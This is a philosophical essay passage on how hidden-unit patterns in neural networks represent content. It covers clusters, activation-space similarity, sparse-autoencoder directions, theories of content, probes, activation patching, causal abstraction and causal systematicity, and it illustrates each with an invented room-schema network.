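The region's content is the class with the highest value. Suppose that 16 of the 80 training rooms are kitchens, and that 15 kitchens and one office fall in the refrigerator region. For kitchens the value is 0.1875 × log₂(0.1875 ÷ 0.04), or about 0.42. For offices it is about −0.02. The region's content is therefore *kitchen*, even though one office lies inside it and one kitchen outside. This tolerance of misplaced samples is an advantage, but the result depends on which classes go into the formula. With the classes "has a refrigerator" and "has no refrigerator", the same region's content would probably have been *has a refrigerator*.

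The method suits a network with a few output categories better than it suits the room network. Forty boundaries can divide a six-dimensional space into as many as 4,598,479 regions. Each region corresponds to one complete set of 40 answers, so a kitchen with a clock and a kitchen without one lie in different regions. Forming a single kitchen region requires merging many of these, and the output units don't show which ones to merge. Clustering works better here because it can reveal a grouping that no output unit represents.

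Townsend raises the difficulty, for both kinds of region, that a network processes only its current activity pattern, never a region. One could reply that every pattern in the region is a vehicle with the same content, but then the region is a way of grouping vehicles rather than a vehicle itself.

### Whether two networks can share contents

Two people can both think that the kitchen is cold, even though their brains differ cell by cell. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the 1990s that connectionists couldn't explain this. They were criticizing the philosopher Paul Churchland's "state-space semantics", in which a pattern gets its content from its position in activation space. In his early version, each axis stood for a feature, so comparing two networks requires matching their axes, which is impossible if one network has more hidden units than the other. Fodor and Lepore illustrated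 the problem with *wet and potable*, which differs in content from *wet and potable and H₂O*.

In 1998 Churchland changed his view. He now held that a pattern's content depends on its position relative to the other meaningful patterns in the space, together with its causal relations to things in the world. He illustrated this with imaginary networks that recognise the faces of four families. The average patterns for the four families can be joined to form a shape, and this shape can be the same in two networks even if it is rotated or shifted in one of them.

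Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had found a way to measure this kind of likeness. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden patterns for every pair of samples, then compared these distances with the corresponding ones in another network. (Shea describes this as a comparison of rank orders and Townsend as an ordinary correlation, but either way a perfect match scores 1.) The score doesn't depend on the number of hidden units or on overall scale, so two networks still score 1 if the only difference is that one spreads all the samples twice as far apart.

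According to Townsend, networks that received the colours in the same encoding scored above 0.9 against one another. When the number of hidden units ranged from one to ten, networks with at least three again scored about 0.9. Ten networks with five hidden units each, trained from different random weights, scored 0.93. The hidden layers scored only about 0.2 to 0.3 against the inputs, so the networks hadn't simply copied the arrangement they received. But networks whose inputs had only an arbitrary relation to the light reflected by the samples did not match the others.

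Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that a measure of similar content makes no sense unless contents can also be identical. Shea accepts the principle but denies that it undermines Churchland's view. Two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would score exactly 1 on the measure, so identical content is possible, even if rare in practice. Shea also argues that the objection about axes works only if single units carry content. Two room networks of different sizes can both group the kitchens together.

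He nevertheless thinks that a high score requires more than shared content. Two networks could have the same five clusters in different arrangements, with bedrooms next to offices in one and next to living rooms in the other. The networks would then score badly, but on his account their clusters would still have the same contents.

Even a perfect similarity score might not determine what the networks' states represent. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) argues that Churchland's kind of similarity allows more than one translation between two networks' concepts. The argument is inspired by W. V. Quine's thesis that no fact determines what a speaker's words refer to.

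### Tests on colours and faces

Townsend compared these accounts on 660 networks that classified colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation. He took the average hidden pattern for each category, such as red, and measured how similarly different networks arranged these averages. For networks with the same task, the correlations were between 0.92 and 0.98. Nobody had trained the networks to put red nearer to yellow than to green, but the arrangements also matched the Munsell colour system, a standard ordering of colours based on human judgement, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

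Townsend concludes that the results favour structural resemblance, the view that hidden-unit patterns represent because the relations among them mirror relations among the things represented. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defend this view, and Churchland's later position is close to it. Townsend also takes the results to contradict Shea's view that the relations between clusters do not help determine content.

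They seem to me weaker evidence against Shea than that.

 

Shea can accept that the clusters are arranged regularly and still deny that this arrangement is part of what they represent. The colour networks only had to name the right category, and Townsend himself says they made no explicit use of the relations between categories.

His earlier tests on photographs of faces also help Shea. Networks with between five and 25 hidden units learned to recognise individuals accurately. Across all the photographs, their hidden layers scored 0.83 on one set of faces and 0.74 on another. But when Townsend compared only the average patterns for each person, the correlation fell to 0.07 on both sets. These networks agreed on which photographs belonged together and hardly at all on which people resembled each other. Shared clusters were evidently enough for the task. (With 80 hidden units, the correlation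 between the averages rose above 0.8.)

The room network is a harder case for Shea than either of these, because relations between patterns do affect what it fills in, as when it adds a fireplace to the bedroom.

### Clusters in the data

Clusters may reveal less about a network than they appear to. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, bases this worry on work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who used no network. They counted which words occurred in nearby positions before and after each common word in a large body of text from electronic discussion groups, then grouped words that had similar neighbours. The groups corresponded closely to grammatical and semantic categories, and some were better than those Elman had found in the hidden layer of his word-predicting network. Thornton concludes that cluster analyses like Elman's are primarily informative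 about the network's training data. The same could hold for rooms, since the descriptions of kitchens are already much alike.

A defender of clusters can grant that no network could learn to use information about kinds of room unless the inputs contained it, as Shea says about classification in general. But the data contain many other regularities, so the defender must show that the network has picked out this one. Townsend trained some of his colour networks on different tasks with identical inputs. The correlation between the hidden layers of the hue networks and those of the lightness networks was only 0.17 on one set of samples and 0.07 on the other. If hidden clusters merely reflected the inputs, these networks should have agreed.

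Thornton's worry is still partly justified, since Townsend also found that the average inputs for each category were already arranged much like the average hidden patterns, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. This is partly because averaging by category builds the task into the comparison. Even so, a neat arrangement of averages in the hidden layer is poor evidence that training produced it. A cluster plot also does not show that later units respond to the grouping. Testing that requires changing the hidden pattern and checking whether the output changes as the proposed content predicts.

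### Directions

Clusters are an awkward way to represent features that vary independently. If each of the room network's five sizes could occur with each of the five kinds of room, representing every combination would take 25 clusters, and nothing would mark a large kitchen and a large bedroom as both being large. A single direction could represent size for all five kinds.

A simple way to find a direction is to subtract one average pattern from another. In the earlier table, the average kitchen minus the average bathroom is (0.8, −0.1, 0.1, −0.7, 0.6, −0.7). Multiplying each activation in a pattern by the corresponding number and adding the results gives a score for how far the pattern lies along this direction. Unlike cluster membership, this score comes in degrees. The average kitchen scores 1.00, the average bathroom −1.00 and the school kitchen 0.71.

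According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks, including language models, represent many features as directions, and a pattern is roughly the sum of the directions for the features present. This keeps the microfeatural idea that contents combine, but a feature no longer has to correspond to a single unit. The difficulty is that a space contains infinitely many directions. Shea recognized this when discussing principal components, the directions along which a set of patterns varies most. If one set of axes accounts for the patterns, many others will do so equally well. He therefore wanted most of the components to line up with regions that clusters occupy.

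Researchers on language models mostly rely on sparseness instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity patterns from a large set of directions, using only a few for each pattern. The set can contain many more directions than the layer has units, because most features are absent most of the time. The directions are often easy to label, but it is less clear that they are the model's own units of content. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that a direction for Einstein could be broken down into directions for such things as "scientist" and "Germany". The features found therefore depend partly on the size of the autoencoder.

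Some contents also need more than a single direction to represent them. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. This makes sense because the days repeat, with Sunday next to Monday, and a single direction could not capture that cycle.

Shea's objection about untrained networks also applies to sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models with random weights and obtained features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A readable label for a direction is therefore no better evidence of content than a readable label for a hidden unit.

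## What fixes the content, and how an ascription is tested

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, use the word "feature" both for a direction inside a model and for the property that the direction represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should distinguish the two, because finding the state that carries a content does not explain what gives it that content.

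The trained room network illustrates this problem on a small scale. Let K be the state in which the activity pattern of its six hidden units is close to the average kitchen pattern. Suppose that K occurred for all 16 kitchens in the training data and for none of the other 64 rooms. Suppose also that all 16 kitchens were small and had an oven, a stove and a sink, that no other room had both a stove and a sink, and that no other small room had an oven. K could then mean *kitchen*, *room with a stove and a sink* or *small room with an oven*.

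Suppose someone describes a living room that has a sink, perhaps for a bar. The input includes only the sink, a cupboard and coffee cups. The hidden units go into K, and the outputs fill in a stove, an oven and a refrigerator, none of which the room has. K is false of this room on all three readings and would be true only on a looser one, such as *kitchen or living room with a sink*. To count K as a mistake here, a theory of content has to exclude the looser reading. It also has to choose among the three strict ones.

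### Correlation

On the simplest theory, K represents whatever it correlates with. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recount Jerry Fodor's objections to theories of this kind. A brain state that dogs cause also correlates with the light that dogs reflect and with the image on the retina, so correlation alone doesn't determine that the state represents the dog. K has the same problem, because it correlates with every step in the chain that led to it. Someone imagined a kitchen and said yes to "stove", and a researcher set an input unit to 1.

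Errors are a further problem for a pure correlation theory, as they were with Egan's cat and rat. The living room with a sink causes K, so the theory gives K the content *kitchen or living room with a sink*. That content is true of the living room, so on this theory the hidden layer has not misrepresented it, even though the refrigerator output is wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

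One could count only the correlations that held during training. K occurred only for kitchens then, so its occurrence for the living room counts as an error. But this restriction requires a reason to ignore what happens after training, and correlation doesn't provide one. The restriction also doesn't help us choose among the three strict readings, since all of them fit the training data perfectly.

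### Function

Teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren associate above all with Ruth Millikan, do have a reason, because they tie a state's content to its function, meaning the job its history shaped it to do. That history is mostly natural selection in animals and backpropagation in the room network, where training strengthened the weights that produce K because K helped the outputs to complete descriptions of kitchens. When the living room produces K, the condition that made K useful is absent, so K misrepresents the room.

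Functions also help somewhat in choosing between *kitchen* and *stove and sink*, because a state's function depends partly on the later processes that use it, which here are the 40 output units. K turns on the units for toaster and cupboard and turns off those for bed and bathtub. In training, these outputs were right because the rooms were kitchens. A stove and a sink go with a toaster only because the room is a kitchen, so *kitchen* by itself explains more of K's success than *stove and sink* does. This argument depends on the task, because if the modellers had asked only for the stove and sink outputs, training would have given K a narrower function and the case for *kitchen* would be much weaker.

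Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard problem for these theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a human being, with the same internal organisation but no history. A network version of the case is almost practical. Suppose the random number generator that sets a network's starting weights happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained room network. This untrained network gives the same outputs, including the refrigerator in the living room. But on these theories its K has no function and so represents nothing, which means that the trained network has made a mistake and the untrained one hasn't.

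Shea, whose account of clusters applies to networks like this one, accepts the verdict on Swampman in his later work, according to Landau and Keren. But he allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution, so Swampman's states start to acquire content once he learns from feedback. The lucky network with frozen weights gets no feedback. It could still acquire functions if someone noticed how well it completed kitchens and kept it for that reason. The content of its states would then depend on a decision made outside the network, so examining the network alone would not reveal it.

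### Structural correspondence

On the structural resemblance view, the lucky network's K stands for the same kind of room as the trained network's K from the start, because it has the same place among the hidden patterns. O'Brien (1998) argues in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content* that connectionists are committed to a resemblance theory of this sort, because processing in a network is so closely tied to the vehicles.

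Resemblances are easy to find, so something has to make this one relevant to content. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, agrees with others that relations between the vehicles must play a role in computations about the things represented. He also thinks the mapping needn't be one-to-one, so two slightly different patterns can both map to *kitchen*. The room network meets the requirement at least partly. With the invented weights from the refrigerator example, the average kitchen pattern gives the refrigerator output a net input of 4.0 and the average bathroom pattern gives it −3.4. A pattern exactly halfway between them gives it 0.3, or an activation of 0.57. A pattern's position between the two therefore affects the output in a sensible way.

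On this view, misrepresentation comes in degrees. The pattern for the living room with a sink should lie near the average living room but lies near the average kitchen instead, and the further it is from the average living room, the worse the misrepresentation. But this view does not make the three strict readings any easier to separate. In the training data, the kitchens, the rooms with a stove and a sink, and the small rooms with an oven are the same 16 rooms, so they occupy the same place in any arrangement.

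Landau and Keren make a related objection to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024). As models get larger, their activity patterns become more alike, in that inputs with similar patterns in one model increasingly have similar patterns in another. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that matching similarities don't settle what any state represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that accidental alignment is more likely in larger models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, though some local alignment remained.

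### The interpreter's gloss

On Frances Egan's deflationary account, the difficulty of choosing is a sign that the network contains no such fact. We can fully describe what the trained room network computes as a mathematical function from 40 numbers to six and from six to 40. Saying that K means *kitchen* adds a gloss that connects this calculation to whatever we wanted to explain, such as the network's success in completing kitchens.

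Under that gloss, the living room is a mistake. A plumber who used the same network to find rooms with a water supply might gloss K as *room with plumbing*, and would count the living room as correct. Neither is misreading the network. The facts still limit the choice, since a gloss of *bedroom* would make nearly every success in training count as a failure. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that there is one true division, and judge proposals by how well they help us understand, predict and control the network. One can accept this view of the parts and still think that the content of each part is a matter of fact.

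The labels on the input units support Egan's side, since the modellers chose them. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the philosopher Lormand (1991) remarks that the letters beside the nodes, or units, in a small network diagram are not parts of the model and only specify what the nodes represent. If 40 medical symptoms were distributed over 80 patients exactly as the descriptors are distributed over the 80 rooms, the same training run would produce the same weights, and K would occur for 16 patients with one disease. Nothing inside the network would show whether it was about rooms or patients.

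A functional theorist can reply that the labels record something real. The values of the input unit for "oven" come from two people's answers to questions about ovens, and the values in the medical network come from patients. This seems to show that the labels aren't arbitrary. It also shows that hidden states get their content from the inputs and outputs, so a theory of K assumes an answer about the content of the unit for "oven".

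Lormand (1990) had looked for a fine-grained theory of the content of single nodes the year before, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Classical and connectionist models of cognition*. Such a theory would distinguish contents even when they apply to exactly the same things, as *kitchen* and *room with a stove and a sink* do in the 16 training kitchens. He mainly addresses networks in which only individual nodes represent anything. In his example, a model of reading, one node responds to the word "RUN" and represents its presence but, unlike the sentence "the word RUN is here", has no parts.

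In *Philosophy Research Papers on Cognitive Architecture*, a later summary of his work, Lormand says that the thesis develops the notion of a "simple proposition" as the content of such a node. He claims that these nodes can realise genuine propositional attitudes even though they lack structure. If K were a single hidden unit, its content might be expressed as *kitchen here*, which can be true or false although no part of the unit stands for the room or for its being a kitchen.

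Lormand adds that he has since revised some details, and that he counts inferential role, or what a state follows from and leads to, as a component of content. K leads to a toaster and away from a bathtub. A unit that led only to a stove and a sink would differ from K in content even if the two always came on together. By that standard, K means something much closer to *kitchen*, and its response to the living room is a mistake. A drawback is that contents become interconnected, as Lormand says they are. If every effect of K counted, a slight change to the weight between a hidden unit and the clock output would slightly change what K means.

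### Three criteria and a probe

Whichever theory is right, a researcher who says that K represents kitchens needs something to measure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three criteria that Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

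Researchers usually check the first criterion with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activity patterns. For K, one might record the six hidden activations for 60 of the rooms and label each room as a kitchen or not. The probe has its own six weights and a bias, which training adjusts until its output is near 1 for kitchens and near 0 for other rooms. If the probe also classifies the remaining 20 rooms correctly, the hidden layer carries information about which rooms are kitchens.

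The probe should be simple because a powerful one can do the processing itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. Its output contains the information needed to tell a cat from a chair, but the brain must process that output a good deal further to use it. A sufficiently complicated classifier could do that processing and tell the two apart. A linear probe only multiplies activations by weights and adds them up, which a single unit in the next layer could also do. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is therefore not only present but also in a usable format.

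Usable information may still go unused. Imagine a version of the trained room network with 100 hidden units and the same 40 outputs. Each output unit responds to one weighted sum of the 100 activations. Forty sums can't pin down 100 numbers, so there are at least 60 independent directions in which the hidden pattern can change without affecting any output at all. Suppose the size of the room varies along one of these. A probe could read the size perfectly, and the network would still add a fireplace to large and medium bedrooms equally often. (With six hidden units and 40 varied outputs, almost any change to the hidden pattern will move some output. Even there, a property that a probe can read might affect the wrong ones.)

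### Putting a bathroom's state into a kitchen

Testing whether a network uses the information in a state requires changing the state and observing the effect. An interchange intervention, which some researchers call activation patching, gives part of a network the values it would have had for a different input. One advantage over switching units off or adding noise is that each unit takes a value that real inputs produce.

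The recipe for the room network is short. Run a bathroom through the network and write down its hidden pattern. Then run a kitchen, but before the activity reaches the output units, overwrite some or all of the hidden activations with the bathroom's. Using the average patterns and refrigerator weights from before, with the hidden units numbered 1 to 6, the refrigerator output responds like this:

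| Hidden units taken from the bathroom | Net input | Refrigerator output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| unit 1 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| unit 6 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| units 1 and 6 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| units 1, 4, 5 and 6 | −3.1 | 0.04 |
| all six | −3.4 | 0.03 |

Replacing all six hidden activations is the least informative test. The outputs receive nothing else, so it follows from the wiring that they will describe the bathroom. Partial swaps are more informative. No single replacement in the table turns the refrigerator output off, so a researcher who tested units one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. Replacing four together does turn it off, which suggests that they contribute jointly.

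The refrigerator is only one of 40 outputs, and the others help show what those four units represent. Suppose the kitchen has a window and drapes and the bathroom has neither. Swapping the four units could then have several results, depending on the network's other weights.

| Room described after the swap | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| A bathroom with a window and drapes | The four units carry the kind of room, and the network uses them for that |
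| A bathroom with no window | They carry the kind of room and other details as well |
| The same kitchen without a refrigerator | They carry something much narrower than *kitchen* |
| The same kitchen, unchanged | The network doesn't use them here, or the other two units make up for the change |
| A room with a stove, a bathtub and a bed | The mixed pattern may be unlike any that a real room produces, so the result says little about the normal case |

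The first result would rule out many proposals about K, but it wouldn't distinguish *kitchen* from *small room with an oven*, since a bathroom fits neither description. Distinguishing them requires inputs that fit some of the proposed descriptions but not others. A large kitchen with a refrigerator and a toaster, whose stove someone has removed, is still a kitchen but fits neither of the other descriptions. If it still produces K, and K still leads to a cupboard and a coffeepot, then *kitchen* gains support. A small bedroom with an oven provides the reverse test, because it fits the rival descriptions but isn't a kitchen.

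The living room with a sink can help with the third criterion. We can run the network on it as usual, then replace the values of the four units with their values from an ordinary living room. If the stove and the refrigerator disappear from the output and the sofa and the television return, the state of those four units caused the wrong answer. This would establish most of the claim that the hidden layer misrepresented the room, but the claim still assumes that K was supposed to occur only for kitchens.

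### Vehicles after a change of coordinates

Causal abstraction turns swaps like these into a general standard. A researcher first writes down a simple high-level model, for instance one in which the descriptors determine a variable for the kind of room, and that variable determines the completed description. She then proposes a mapping between the network and the model. The model is a correct abstraction if it makes no difference whether she intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and carries it out on the model. Geiger and colleagues write this as

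τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω gives the matching intervention on the model, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the model's terms. The equation holds for the bathroom intervention if setting the hidden pattern to its bathroom value in the network always leads to the same completed description as setting "kind of room" to *bathroom* in the model. It has to hold for every intervention the mapping covers.

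Geiger and colleagues take their own example from a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious method is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the answers. Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand in which two hidden units are equally active exactly when the first pair matches, and two others do the same for the second pair. Those pairs of units are the vehicles, and they are easy to find.

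In earlier experiments, Geiger found no group of units that played this role in a network trained on the task. The variables appeared only after the hidden layer's activation space was rotated, so that each pattern was described by new axes. An invented example with two hidden units, A and B, shows how that can happen.

| Room | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small kitchen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
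| Large kitchen | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Small bathroom | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Large bathroom | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Replacing the small kitchen's value of A with the large bathroom's changes nothing, because both values are 0.5. Replacing B instead gives the pattern for a large bathroom, so the size changes along with the kind of room. Neither unit alone represents the kind of room. But the sum A + B is 1.4 for kitchens and 0.6 for bathrooms, whatever their size. Giving the small kitchen the large bathroom's sum while keeping its own difference, A − B, changes A to 0.1 and B to 0.5, which is the pattern for a small bathroom. Only the kind of room has changed, so the sum behaves as a variable for the kind of room should.

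Geiger and colleagues conclude from this that a vehicle can be a quantity such as A + B, which one gets by describing the units differently, rather than a unit one can point to on the diagram. With rotations the vehicle is still fairly concrete, since the patterns that mean *kitchen* form a region of activation space, much as on Shea's account. With more complicated changes of coordinates, the vehicle can be less concrete than that.

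They illustrate this with another circuit for the shapes. One variable registers whether the first pair matches. A second works out the final answer from all four shapes, and the output copies the second variable, so the first has no effect on the output. Yet a suitable change of coordinates turns this circuit into the pair-by-pair method. To set "the first pair matches" to *no*, one has to replace the rule for the second variable with one that ignores the first pair. No set of activation values carries the content, so Geiger and colleagues conclude that in such cases we have to identify the vehicle by the operation that puts the circuit into the state of representing that content.

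The equation holds for this circuit, but it seems unlikely that the circuit checks the pairs one by one. A probe could read from it whether the first pair matched, but changing the value that the probe reads would have no effect.

### When the mapping can be anything

According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem is general. If a network solves a task, is large enough to hold a given algorithm for that task, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next, then some mapping makes the algorithm a correct abstraction of the network. So if any mapping is allowed, the network implements every algorithm for the task that fits in it.

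Roughly, if every room produces a different hidden pattern, a flexible enough mapping can recover the whole room from the pattern and calculate any variable from it. With such a mapping, one could attribute to the trained room network an algorithm that first classifies rooms by the number of letters in the names of their contents. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued decades earlier that, on a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Philosophers such as David Chalmers answered that a real computation must have the right causal structure. The new theorem is awkward for this answer because it holds even when that causal structure is required.

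The most common reply in practice is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. A linear mapping can do little computation of its own, and what it finds is in a format that the next layer could use. The restriction also has a decent record, since Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores such a variable non-linearly. But small networks sometimes do. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that a vector's direction stored the symbol, while the vector's size stored its position in the sequence. Linear mappings alone would miss this.

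Another reply is to use an independent theory of content, or some notion of which divisions of a system are natural, to choose among the mappings. This returns us to the four theories. The functional theory may help here, since training never selected anything for the letters in "refrigerator".

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition. Any mapping that satisfies it gives real control over the network, at least in principle, and they accept that as implementation. They also note that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the strange mappings they had proved to exist. A strange mapping lacks explanatory value, because we nearly always want to know what the system will do in cases we haven't tried. A child who solves the shapes task by comparing pairs should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Huang and colleagues (2025), working only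 with linear mappings, found that locating such variables in a model helped to predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task.

For K, this means finding the mapping with 40 of the rooms and testing it on the other 40. Rooms unlike any of the 80, such as a kitchen on a boat, would be an even better test, because a mapping that only records which patterns go with which answers should fail on them. This method works well against the strangest mappings, but it helps less when two simple algorithms give the same answers for every room anyone thinks to try.

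It also leaves the living room with a sink. The high-level model with a variable for *kitchen* predicts that the network won't add a refrigerator to this room, but the network adds one. A model whose variable is *kitchen or living room with a sink* predicts every case correctly, so by accuracy alone it is the better abstraction, and it counts the network's mistake as a correct answer. Fodor's disjunction problem therefore arises for interventions as well as for correlations.

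Geiger and colleagues recognise this, saying that misrepresentation seems to require us to prefer some abstractions over others that may be more accurate. We might prefer the simpler model because it is a better guide to new rooms. Or the system might tend to correct its own wrong answers, in which case the simpler model describes what those corrections move it towards. The room network had such a tendency during training. If the living room had been among the 80 descriptions, its false refrigerator output would have produced an error signal, and backpropagation would have pushed its hidden pattern away from K. Once the weights are frozen, the network can repeat the mistake indefinitely without being corrected.

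## Whether hidden patterns mediate inference

Suppose K does mean *kitchen*. The trained room network receives "oven", goes into K and turns on the sink output. The network may still not have inferred the sink from the room's being a kitchen, because K could be a side effect of the "oven" input while some other part of the hidden pattern turns on the sink.

A woman viewing a flat sees an oven through a doorway and concludes that the room also has a sink. If she inferred this from the thought that the room is a kitchen, her other expectations about the room depend on that thought too. When the agent explains that the room is a showroom for ovens, she gives up her expectations of a sink, a refrigerator and cupboards together. She would also have expected a sink if she had seen a toaster instead. Someone who merely associates ovens with sinks has no such thought to give up, and he could lose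 that association without any change in his association of ovens with cupboards.

### One cause behind many steps

Martin Davies made this kind of shared dependence a requirement in his papers on tacit knowledge, which guides what people do although they can't state it. He built on an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker has learned what each sentence means separately, while another has learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, so a comprehension test can't tell them apart. But the second speaker has a single state, her knowledge of whom "Ann" refers to, that helps cause her understanding of all ten sentences about Ann. If she lost that knowledge, she would no longer understand any of the ten, whereas the first speaker could forget one and keep the other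 nine.

For Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule if the steps that fit the rule have a common causal explanation. He calls a process with this property causally systematic. A process is systematic relative to a pattern of steps, which needn't come from logic. Barnden, in *Connectionism, Generalization and Propositional Attitudes*, gives the example of the inference from "this person can speak" to "this person can hear". He counts it as systematic if the system can make it about anyone, under any description.

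Davies's case for a language of thought in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* relies on the requirement that a single mechanism produce a thinker's related inferences. Roughly, someone who has the concept of a kitchen will draw the same conclusions about any room she takes to be one, and her grasp of the concept should explain all of those inferences. For one mechanism to produce them all, the states that trigger it must share a physical property that it responds to. Such a property works much like a word, since it can recur in different thoughts and have the same effect each time.

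Typical trained networks seem to have no such common mechanism. Each weight contributes to many transitions, and each transition depends on many weights. The explanation of how "oven" leads to "sink" therefore involves a different mixture of weights from the explanation of how "toaster" does. The pattern for a given content may also vary with whatever else is active, which would leave the mechanism without a fixed property to respond to. Davies concluded that it is only approximately true to say that such a network knows a rule. He also saw that if our own minds turned out to work like these networks, we might have to ask whether we have thoughts and concepts in the ordinary sense.

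One problem with the criterion is that it groups trained networks with look-up tables. A table with one line for each of the 80 rooms also has no common cause behind its answers, but it has no answer for an 81st room, which a trained network may complete correctly. Davies's verdict also depends on the level of description. It is convincing if the candidates for a common cause are single weights or units. But if vehicles can be clusters or directions, as in Shea's account and the work on causal abstraction, two inputs that use different weights might still produce the same state, and that state could be the common cause.

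### The two room networks compared

In the 1986 room network, each kitchen item supports every other through a separate weight. If four items (oven, stove, refrigerator and toaster) serve as evidence and three (sink, cupboard and coffeepot) as conclusions, there are 12 inferences from one item to another, each carried by its own weight. In general, k items that support m others need k × m connections. Deleting the weight between oven and sink does not affect the direct link from toaster to cupboard.

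A trained network could make the same 12 inferences with seven connections. Each of the four items excites a hidden state, which in turn excites each of the three conclusions. In general, k items and m conclusions need k + m connections. Deleting the connection from the hidden state to one conclusion, the sink, weakens the four inferences to that conclusion, and disabling the hidden state weakens all 12. Evans's two speakers differ in the same way, since one learns 10 × 10 sentences individually and the other learns 10 + 10 words.

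(This comparison is an analysis of what the two designs allow. Nobody has published a trained version of the 1986 network in which the kitchen inferences were found to work like this.)

When "oven" was clamped in the original network, the sink unit received input from other kitchen units as they came on, so a half-completed kitchen pattern helped to produce the finished one. This is mediation of a sort, but not by a common state, because each of those units acts on the sink unit through its own weight, and there is no *kitchen* unit through which they all act.

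Davies's criterion also gives a different answer for a narrower pattern of inference. When the 1986 network infers "this room has a sink" from "this room has an oven", it uses the same weight for every room, so it is causally systematic with respect to that pattern. It is not causally systematic with respect to the broader pattern, from any sign of a kitchen to anything that kitchens contain, which is the one that would justify saying that the network reasons by way of *kitchen*.

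### Ovens, ceilings and symmetric weights

Inference is usually stronger in one direction than the other. An oven is good evidence for a ceiling, because ovens are nearly always indoors, but a ceiling is poor evidence for an oven. The 1986 network has symmetric weights, so any difference between the two directions has to come from the biases.

Here are invented counts for 80 rooms, using the formulas for the weights and biases given earlier.

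| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Weight | Bias of first | Bias of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven, ceiling | 15 | 1 | 60 | 4 | 0 | −1.39 | 2.71 |
| oven, sink | 15 | 1 | 17 | 47 | 3.72 | −1.39 | −0.41 |

In a network with only the oven and ceiling units, when the oven is clamped on, the ceiling unit has a net input of 2.71 and comes on. When the ceiling is clamped on, the oven unit has a net input of −1.39 and stays off. The weight between the two is 0, so the ceiling unit would have come on even if the oven had been absent. The network therefore reached the right conclusion without using the premise, although its responses look like sound judgement about which conclusion to draw.

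The oven and the sink show the opposite problem. With the oven clamped on, the sink's net input is 3.72 − 0.41, or about 3.3, so it comes on, as it should. With the sink clamped on, the oven's net input is 3.72 − 1.39, or about 2.3, so it also comes on. But only 15 of the 32 rooms with a sink in these data have an oven, since the others are mostly bathrooms, so inferring an oven from a sink is wrong more often than right. The difference in biases is too small to keep the oven off. In the full network, other units could correct the error, for example if the bathtub were clamped on. The trained version doesn't have this problem because its route from the oven input to the sink output has different weights from its route from the sink input to the oven output.

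### How to tell whether there is a common state

A hidden layer makes a shared *kitchen* state possible, but training might not produce one. Suppose two very small networks each have the inputs "oven" and "toaster" and the outputs "sink" and "cupboard". In the pooled network, both inputs excite hidden unit 1, which excites both outputs. In the separate network, the oven excites hidden unit 1 and the toaster excites hidden unit 2, and each of these units excites both outputs. The networks give identical answers to every input, but silencing hidden unit 1 distinguishes them, because it blocks both inputs in the pooled network and only the oven in the separate one.

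| Input | Hidden unit 1 | Outputs of pooled network | Outputs of separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | free to change | sink, cupboard | sink, cupboard |
| toaster | free to change | sink, cupboard | sink, cupboard |
| oven | held at 0 | none | none |
| toaster | held at 0 | none | sink, cupboard |

Only the last row distinguishes the two networks. Someone who found unit 1 by studying ovens and then tested it only on ovens would get the same result from both.

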